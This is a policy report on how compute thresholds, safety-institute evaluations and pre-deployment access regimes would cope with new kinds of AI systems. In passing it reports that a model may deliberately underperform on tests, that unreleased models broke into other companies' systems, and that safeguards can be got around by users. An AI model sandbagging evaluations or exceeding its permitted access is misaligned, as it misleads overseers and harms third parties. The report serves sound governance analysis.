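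Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and regulators generally count the student's training but not the teacher's. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

The objection based on reasoning training may weaken with time. In 2025 the compute used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon make up most of the total training compute. Both EU and Californian law count this compute, so a developer who uses a lot of it will cross the threshold anyway. Distillation is a harder problem, but somebody still has to train the teacher model, and that developer is likely to be above the threshold.

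Hooker (2024) criticizes compute thresholds more broadly in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She points out that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also shows that small models can beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The saving in compute was smaller than the difference in size suggests, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The usual approximation gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B, a roughly fivefold saving, which is still large for two models released seven months apart.

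Caputo worries more about how regulators choose which models to examine. He argues that Article 51 of the AI Act works in practice because a few well-known companies lead the field, so the Commission knows whose next model to look at. If the largest pretraining run no longer produces the best model, more companies can compete, and officials can't rely on already knowing which ones matter.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

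*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^25 FLOP today would require 10^24 after about 2.1 years and 10^23 after about 4.2.

The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. A tenfold fall would therefore take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other researchers, used test scores instead and found a somewhat faster but broadly consistent rate. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 would have needed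 10^24 by early 2026.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve. If the aim is to find the most advanced models, the threshold can stay where it is or even rise, because the leading companies use the better algorithms too and still train with more compute than everyone else. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and would cover only the top 10 to 20 models.

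A more efficient architecture wouldn't necessarily make such a threshold useless. If its algorithm also improved with scale, large companies would copy it and train versions with 10^26 FLOP, which existing laws would cover. The danger lies in the period before they do, or in an algorithm that is already dangerous at 10^24 FLOP.

The last big change of architecture is mildly reassuring here. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and that small training runs benefited much less than large ones. But another change could follow a different pattern, and Byrnes expects one that will.

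A compute threshold is also unlikely to reveal that someone has found such an algorithm. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments had required. About half needed no more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, 1/250,000 of the EU threshold. These figures leave out failed attempts and later tests at scale, but even a hundred times as much compute would have been below that threshold.

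### How much computation does a human being need?

People who expect AI to need far less compute often point to the brain, which learns skilled work without a data centre. Joe Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He used several methods, one of which was to estimate how many signals pass between neurons and how many operations it would take to reproduce the effect of each. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and many of his estimates fell between 10^13 and 10^17.

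Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. Multiplying gives the computation in a brain from birth to the age of thirty.

| FLOP per second | Total over 30 years | Above the Commission's 10^23 criterion? | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | No | No | No |
| 10^15 (central estimate) | 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | Yes | Yes | On the line |

In the bottom row, whether Carlsmith's high figure reaches California's threshold depends on rounding. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, which gives a total of 9.5 × 10^25, just short of the threshold. His central figure equals the total assumed for the low-compute learner, and Byrnes's guess of about 2 × 10^22 is near the bottom of the range.

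The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the structure and instincts of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. A developer without a similar starting point might need far more compute. Carlsmith was also estimating what it takes to run a brain, and nobody knows how to write software that learns as well with the same number of operations. GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the central estimate for a human upbringing, and still couldn't do most people's jobs.

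On the other hand, thirty years of computation includes sleep and much activity unrelated to learning a profession, and an artificial learner could skip much of this. It could also share what it learned with every copy of itself, so a company would need to train it only once. The calculation shows that a total below 10^25 gives no assurance that a system is less capable than a person. It doesn't show when, or whether, anyone will build a system that matches a person with so little compute.

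### Who can change the number?

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. California and New York have no equivalent procedure, so their legislatures would have to pass a new law to change their thresholds.

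So far most of the pressure has been to raise the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, with reviews twice a year, because too many models now exceed 10^25 for officials to examine properly. Their estimates of how many would do so by August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025.

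The Commission has moved slowly since then. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 on July 27, according to *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the law. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reported that the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

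Raising the threshold is easy, since companies want it and it gives officials less to do. But after an architectural shift, the Commission might have to lower it. A threshold of 10^23 operations would catch the low-compute learner but also many ordinary language models that pose no systemic risk, which is why Erben and colleagues regard a reduction as a last resort. The Commission could instead set a separate threshold for the new kind of system. Executive Order 14110 did this for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which developers had to report above 10^23 operations instead of 10^26. To set a special threshold, however, officials must know that the new kind of system exists and define it in a way that its developers can't easily evade.

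Adjusting the threshold automatically wouldn't help much either. Hooker proposes setting it at a percentile of the models released each year. If the percentile were based on compute alone, it would rise with the largest training runs and miss a system that needed far less compute. Hooker would avoid this by combining compute with measures of performance in a single risk index, which could flag a model that performed unusually well for its size.

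The AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider, including the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and its number of users. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. These criteria suit the low-compute learner well, and the non-language agent too if it counts as a general-purpose AI model.

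The route depends on the Commission finding the model. Developers must record their training compute, but for models below the threshold they have to hand over the record only on request. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They designed this check to expose companies that under-report, but it could also find an honest company with a much better algorithm. The Commission hasn't made designation easier to use. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that an internal document had lowered the priority of the rules on designation criteria for 2026.

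### What happened to export limits on computers

The United States has already spent decades updating a limit on computing power. During the 1990s it controlled exports of fast computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). AI laws instead limit the total number of operations in a training run, but the export limit went out of date in much the same way. In 1996 a computer for a military buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under the controls.

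Presidents Clinton and Bush repeatedly raised the limits, and by early 2002 the limit for those countries was 190,000 MTOPS. Congress had slowed the process in 1997 by requiring a 180-day wait before a change took effect, but it shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000.

Besides making faster chips, engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that could do a supercomputer's work, even if each machine was under the limit. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. The Commerce Department replaced it in April 2006 with "adjusted peak performance", which counts floating-point operations and gives the vector processors typical of specialised supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary processors. Officials had to raise the new limit repeatedly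 too.

Changing the number took months, but changing the metric took more than five years after the auditors' report. The delay probably did limited harm, since an outdated limit mostly meant that exporters had to apply for licences to sell unremarkable computers. Those exporters had good reason to complain, and their complaints kept prompting changes to the limit. A compute threshold that was too high for a new kind of AI would prompt no such complaints.

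### Revenue, spending and measured capability

A law can also apply to certain developers instead of certain models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose covering companies that spend heavily on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including its internal research, and that a definition tied to one way of training models will soon be outdated.

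A spending trigger of this kind would still work well for any system that a large company builds. If Google or OpenAI discovered the low-compute learner's algorithm, it would cover them however little the final training run cost. California's revenue test wouldn't do this, because it applies only to developers whose models already exceed the compute threshold.

Spending is a better measure than revenue for catching newcomers, because a well-funded company such as AMI Labs can do years of research before it sells much. Neither measure would catch the small company in the test case, whose training run cost less than a million dollars. Lawmakers could lower the spending threshold, but they would then impose the same duties on thousands of ordinary software firms.

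Measured capability comes closest to what regulators want to know, and the American order on covered frontier models already relies on it for hacking. A report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the EU, proposes measuring capability more generally. It combines models' scores on many existing benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. A regulator could then treat models with a high combined score as having high-impact capabilities. The low-compute learner would score high despite its small training run. The non-language agent couldn't take most of today's tests, so someone would have to build new ones before it could be scored meaningfully.

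Heim and Koessler give several reasons not to use such scores as the first filter. A regulator gets them only during or after training, a developer can choose flattering tests, and a model may deliberately underperform. Testers also struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, because they may have failed to bring it out. Above all, evaluation takes too much skilled work for a regulator to do it for every model.

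CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that recommends another measure, how widely a model has spread. Annex XIII already presumes that a model has a high market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting users works for any architecture, but a dangerous system can do damage while its developer is still the only user.

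These triggers fail in different cases, so a law that applied when any one of them was met would be harder to escape than one that required them all. A company could be covered because it spent a lot, used a lot of compute, or had a model that did well on a test. The small company with the low-compute learner would still be covered only through the test, and only if it volunteered its model or an official had a reason to ask for it.

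## Could the safety institutes test a different kind of system?

A law that covers AI systems because of what they can do depends on reliable tests of those capabilities. Governments rely mainly on their safety institutes for this testing, and the institutes have spent three years building tests for language models. They could run nearly all of these tests on the low-compute learner if it reads and writes. They could also run them on the continual learner, but the scores would be harder to interpret. They couldn't run most of them on the non-language agent.

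### What the institutes own

The institutes' mandates would cover all three test systems. Araujo and colleagues connect the institutes' focus on safety to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023. Its description of the main risks covers highly capable general-purpose models and narrow AI with harmful abilities, without mentioning language. The American institute's current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), doesn't refer to a technique either.

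Araujo and colleagues divide the institutes' work into research on how to measure dangerous abilities, standards that turn those measurements into regular procedures, and cooperation, which means sharing what they learn with companies and other governments. In 2024 the UK institute tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act autonomously in ways people would struggle to control. It also tested whether users could get around a model's safeguards. The tests of expert knowledge and safeguards concern what a model tells its users, so they make little sense for a system that doesn't produce language.

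The stock of tests has grown a lot since then. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The institute also has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and a series of simulated company networks. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported that NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, would grade models on data that nobody else has.

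Much of the American institute's strength comes from other agencies. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced in November 2024. The first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, contributing experts and technical infrastructure in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security. These resources don't depend on language, and a laboratory that can handle dangerous materials safely might be even more useful for testing a robot than for checking a chatbot's answers.

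The institutes also test together through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. Later exercises included agents. Practice at running the same test in several countries would help with any architecture, but these tests require a system that can process text.

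Few institutes build tests from scratch, so replacing the tests after a change of architecture could take longer. By 2024 Japan's institute had announced that it wouldn't do its own research and development, and Araujo and colleagues expected the EU and Canada to depend on British and American work too. Most of the network might have to wait for the British and American institutes to build new tests.

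### Inspect and its chat messages

Inspect is open-source software that UK AISI released in May 2024 and now develops with Meridian Labs. Its documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, describes it as a framework for "frontier AI evaluations" in one place and for "large language model evaluations" in another, and the second, narrower description fits the code better.

A test in Inspect is called a task, and it has three parts:

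- The dataset is usually a table with an input column and a target column. The input is a prompt, and the target is the ideal answer or guidance for grading.
- The solver gets an answer out of the model. It may just send the prompt, or it may run the model as an agent that uses tools over many turns.
- The scorer grades the output by comparing text, by asking a language model to judge it, or by running custom code.

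One example in the documentation is HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense in physical situations. One question describes groomers showing how to groom a pet, and the model has to pick the letter of the most sensible continuation. The non-language agent couldn't answer this question, even if it were excellent at grooming dogs.

The testing software, like the datasets, is built around language. According to UK AISI's *Solvers*, the information that passes through a task is mainly the chat history and the model's output. Some of the built-in solvers rewrite the prompt, for example to ask the model to reason step by step. To connect a new kind of model, a programmer writes a function that accepts a list of chat messages and returns a model output, according to UK AISI's *Model APIs*.

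For a low-compute learner that reads and writes, this would probably be a short job, and the 200 evaluations would then run without further changes. For the non-language agent, a programmer could put video frames into the messages and represent movements as tool calls. That would be awkward because Inspect's standard agent reasons, calls a tool, looks at the result and repeats, whereas a robot has to adjust its grip many times a second.

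A custom solver would work better, since it can run arbitrary Python code. The code could start a physics simulator, let the agent act in it, and record whether anything harmful happened. Inspect would still run the tests and keep the logs, but somebody would have to build the simulator, design every task, and find a way to give the agent a goal without words, perhaps with a picture of the finished job.

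The sandboxes would carry over better than the chat functions. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without reaching real systems. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the model runs outside the sandbox and Inspect passes its commands in, so testers can replace the model and keep the environment. The American institute and two private testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, have adopted parts of the toolkit.

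With a continual learner, this separation would protect less than it does now. If the system practised breaking into computers inside the sandbox, it would store the new skill in its parameters, which are outside. Testers would have to work on a copy and delete it afterwards, or they might return a more dangerous system than the one they received.

### Simulated company networks

UK AISI's simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, come closer to measuring harm directly. The institute's earlier tests were mostly capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden on a vulnerable server. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a February 2025 talk by the institute's Mahmoud Ghanem, explains that it built the ranges because these puzzles are easy to grade but unrealistic. Most use only Linux servers, every machine can reach every other, and there is rarely any monitoring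 to evade. A range can include Windows machines, firewalls and false trails, and testers can check whether an attacker achieved a goal, such as getting data out of the network.

The first well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence.

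The hardest of these, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the newer model had succeeded 12 times out of 12. The models ran without their cyber safeguards and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

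In a range, the part that represents the harm is fairly easy to separate from the part that connects to a language model. The first part consists of the machines, the protected data and the list of steps that lead to the data. A human hacker could attack the same network, and testers could score the attempt in the same way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the second part, as used for The Last Ones: a standard agent loop, hacking tools, a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and a method for condensing the agent's history when it gets too long. Testers could replace all of this without changing the network.

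The institutes would still have to find out how much effort to allow the system during a test. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a smaller budget would have made it look weaker. For a system that doesn't use tokens, testers could set a limit in hours or dollars, but at first nobody would know how high to set it to show what the system could do.

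Repeated runs are harder to interpret for the continual learner than for a fixed model. If a fixed model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, it succeeds twelve times in a row with probability *p*^12, which is below 5% unless *p* is at least about 0.78. Twelve out of twelve is therefore good evidence that a fixed model would usually succeed. But a continual learner's chance of success could rise with every run as it learned about the network, and it might succeed on the twelfth run only because it remembered the first eleven. Testers would need to restore the same saved copy before each run. They would also want to let one copy keep learning, to see how fast it improved.

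The non-language agent can't type commands, so it would fail on an ordinary company network. Another UK AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems, but it also has ordinary IT sections. Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in those sections, so the institute warned that the model's failure to complete the range was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The non-language agent would get stuck there too, even if it were very good at running or wrecking a cooling plant. Testers could start it at the plant's controls instead, but they would then need a realistic simulation of the plant.

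Ghanem also mentions that an earlier change in AI made some tests outdated. When the institute looked for existing ranges, it found some that were "over fit to historic AI capabilities", because their makers had designed them for the reinforcement learning systems of the early 2020s, and language-model agents struggled with different things. Ranges for training people had weaknesses too, but Ghanem considered them a good starting point. This was only a brief remark in a talk, but it suggests that a test lasts longer if its designers focus more on the target than on the kind of AI that will attack it.

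*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy. A new test takes roughly that long when the team already has experience, suitable software and help from a security agency. A first test of dangerous physical skills would probably take longer. The models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute tested them on it, so the institute will need harder tests soon even if the architecture stays the same.

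### A chemistry exam for chatbots

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts selected questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. For example, a question might ask how to synthesise a protein that could be useful or harmful. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered around half of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. When models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually still answered it.

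The part of DualChem that describes harm is small but valuable. It is the experts' judgement of which areas of chemistry are sensitive and how serious misuse of each answer could be. Everything else depends on language, since the model has to read a question, write an answer and decide whether to refuse. Scale's research lead said one aim was to find out how much a novice could gain from using a large language model.

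The low-compute learner could take this exam in its current form, but its score at the time of testing might understate the danger, because a system that learns from little data could get half the answers wrong, read a textbook and then get most of them right.

Scale AI keeps the questions private because models that have seen a test can do well on it without having the underlying ability. A continual learner might remember the questions after taking the test once. If it did, the government could not reuse them unless the testers could delete the copy they had tested.

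Testers would have to replace the questions with a laboratory exercise for the non-language agent. They might give it equipment and harmless chemicals and see whether it could complete a process that normally requires a trained chemist. The experts' severity ratings would help testers choose which processes to imitate. Refusals would be difficult to measure, because an agent that doesn't move its arm might have declined the task or might not have understood it.

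The American institute has known for some time that question sets have this limit. In late 2024 it asked outsiders about current and possible future ways to test chem-bio AI models, which are specialised systems for chemistry and biology (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI*, 2024). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, answered in its *Response to NIST RFI* that two well-known question sets, GPQA and WMDP, were meant for chatbots, not chem-bio models. Yet the partnership's first product, two years later, was another test for language models. That was a sensible priority while novices were getting their advice from chatbots, but it added little that the institute could use on the non-language agent.

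### Does knowledge of harms last longer than the tests?

The case for optimism is that the institutes' most valuable knowledge is about the dangers themselves. A nerve agent is just as toxic whatever kind of system helped to make it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends an approach whose questions make sense for any architecture. Testers should first specify the harmful outcome and how bad it must be to count. They should then ask who would cause it, what that person could already do, which bottleneck the model removes, and how much faster, larger or easier to hide the attack becomes.

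On this view, testers would lose their skill at drawing out a model's abilities, much of which is knowing how to talk to a language model. Ghanem describes testers who play an unsophisticated attacker and ask the model to explain the steps, or who give an agent hints between its actions. None of this would work on a system without language. The loss would be dangerous because a system that testers don't know how to operate gets a low score and so looks safe.

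However, the descriptions of harm also contain assumptions about language. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some participants had up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison. The experiment is based on a particular picture of how a catastrophe would happen, in which somebody lacks knowledge, an AI system supplies it in words, and the person does the physical work.

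The non-language agent would remove a different bottleneck, because it would most help someone who already had the instructions but lacked the practical skill to carry them out. A tester who assumed it posed the same risk as a language model would look for leaked knowledge and find none. This problem hardly applies to the cyber ranges, where the AI system carries out the attack itself. So the institutes could keep their lists of the worst outcomes and the experts who judge them, but for biology and chemistry they would have to work out again how an AI system might cause those outcomes.

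The continual learner and the low-compute learner are more like language models, because both can still advise people in words. But users could teach the continual learner a dangerous method after the test, and the low-compute learner might learn one from a handful of papers. Testers would need to measure how quickly each system can learn a dangerous skill, which none of the three instruments does.

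## Would pre-deployment access arrangements still give governments a look in time?

Safety institutes can test only the systems that developers let them use. Governments have therefore negotiated pre-deployment access, which lets officials examine a model before its release. The American, British and European arrangements differ in timing and legal force, but all developed around companies that finish training a large language model before putting it on sale.

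### What developers have agreed to

The American arrangements began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The memorandums were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company that stopped cooperating would face no penalty.

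Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and by then Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST's description doesn't limit them to language models, so their terms would probably still apply after a change of architecture.

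UK AISI also depends on what developers choose to share. Its access came into doubt in September 2026, when the White House asked for American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By then, Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

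The EU relies more on documents. Its Code of Practice is a set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. A signatory whose model poses systemic risk must report on the model's risks to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. It must also normally let independent evaluators test the model. The Act itself lets the AI Office demand access to a model, including its source code, even after release, to check compliance or investigate systemic risk.

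Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, added another American route to pre-deployment access. Under section 3, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a status that depends on its hacking ability. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no minimum period for the government's access.

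### A framework that outsiders can't read

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details, and a White House official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said they finished on schedule. Officials didn't immediately explain which metrics they would use or how they would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10.

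Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the small company behind the low-compute learner planned to publish the learner's weights, the framework wouldn't apply, however good the system was at hacking. The vague wording about national security might cover the non-language agent, but the tests Rozen describes measure hacking.

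Mingyan Liu's *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, published on the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) page, objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evidence before the agencies decide. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

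Outside assessors would be more useful after an architectural shift than they are now. The NSA's expertise is in signals and computer security, so it is well placed to judge a language model's hacking ability but less so to judge a robot controller. Lincoln Laboratory has worked on physical technology such as radar since the 1950s. But an extra review takes time, and the order allows only 30 days.

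### A finished model and a release date

Access arrangements work best when officials already know the developer, the developer willingly hands over a finished model before a planned release, and the model can't do harm before that release. The three test systems differ in which of these conditions they fail to meet.

The continual learner keeps changing after release, so officials would need to examine it repeatedly. If it learned from 10 billion tokens of use a day, as in the earlier example, a year of use would add almost a quarter to its original training compute, and officials who examined it only before release would see none of the effects. The 2024 memorandums allow repeated examination because they cover models after release, and the AI Office's power to demand access allows it too. The executive order provides only for a single period before trusted partners get the model. If every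 customer's copy learns separately, officials would also have to choose which copy to test, because thousands of different systems could soon share one name.

A developer can finish and freeze the non-language agent, but 30 days would be too short for testers who have no suitable tests. Zero Energy alone took experts five months to build. Officials who first saw the agent a month before release might spend most of that month working out how to give it instructions. They would need a working version perhaps six months before release. The order lets developers approach the government about models under development, but a robotics company might not think to ask for an assessment of its agent's hacking ability.

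A robot may not have a clear release date. Its developer could try it in one customer's warehouse, extend the trial to ten, and begin general sales only a year later. An access agreement for such systems would need to specify an event other than release, such as the first use outside the developer's premises.

Thirty days might be enough to evaluate a low-compute learner that reads and writes, because the institutes could run their existing tests on it. The harder problem is that officials may never have heard of its developer.

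### Harm before anyone releases the model

By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that an AI model had broken into another company's systems. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the breach Meta disclosed happened during safety testing. A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models, a gap that the breach of Hugging Face had exposed. A government that gets a model 30 days before its release to partners may therefore get it too late.

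Companies also use unreleased models for their own work, such as writing code and doing AI research. NIST's count of evaluations shows that officials see some of these models. But the order and the Code both set their deadlines by release, so a company that keeps a model for itself never reaches the deadline. A recital in the AI Act exempts models that a company uses purely internally, if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so it is arguable whether a powerful model that never goes on sale is exempt.

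California's Senate Bill 53 addresses internal use more directly. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This schedule would suit the continual learner because it doesn't depend on a release. But officials receive a summary of the company's own assessment rather than access to the model, and the duty applies only to developers above the state's compute and revenue thresholds.

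A change of architecture could make internal use more common. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a language model needs many customers to recover the money. The developer of the low-compute learner would have far less to recover, and could earn it by having the system trade shares or design products, without releasing it. The continual learner would gain new skills from internal use. After six months of work on its developer's security team, it might be much better at hacking than when its original training ended.

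### Abilities that appear after the test

Even a language model whose weights don't change can become more dangerous after a government has tested it. Goemans and colleagues attribute this to "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from pretraining or standard post-training. They worry mainly that users will draw out capabilities after release that evaluators failed to draw out before it.

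The easiest gain comes from using more computation at inference, when the model answers. Goemans and colleagues cite a small model, Qwen3-4B, that performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it repeatedly combined its own draft answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. So a user with a bigger budget can exceed the test result, and attackers may be able to use a freely available model with more computation instead of the best one.

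Software built around a model can also add abilities. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Such systems cost little compared with pretraining, and anyone can copy a design once it is published.

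Some users also have restricted assets that the developer lacks, such as undisclosed software flaws, unpublished data on pathogens or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. Governments are among the few users with such assets. The American agreements' provision for classified testing is therefore valuable, because officials can combine a model with secrets that they couldn't give its developer.

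Continual learning would weaken early testing further, because the model would keep changing after the test. Embodiment, which means connecting a model to sensors and moving parts, would also weaken it, because testers might examine a model in a kitchen robot and a customer could then install the same model in an excavator. Embodiment also turns errors and successful attacks on safeguards into physical dangers. Goemans and colleagues have in mind robots with language models as their "brains", but the same problem would arise with the non-language agent.

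The argument applies less well to the low-compute learner, whose advantage would be in the model itself. A pre-release test examines the model, so officials could learn a great deal from one if they got access in time.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any addition can achieve. They acknowledge that many famous demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and they want testing before release to continue alongside other measures. UK AISI's results on Zero Energy partly support the objection, because only the newest models broke in. Goemans and colleagues reply that additions give more people access to dangerous abilities, even if the best model sets the upper limit.

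### Remedies beyond a single test

One of their remedies is to estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, since a developer can't find the most that the model could ever do. This approach suits the continual learner if testers count teaching as a resource. For example, they could let a skilled hacker train a copy for a week and then measure what it had learned.

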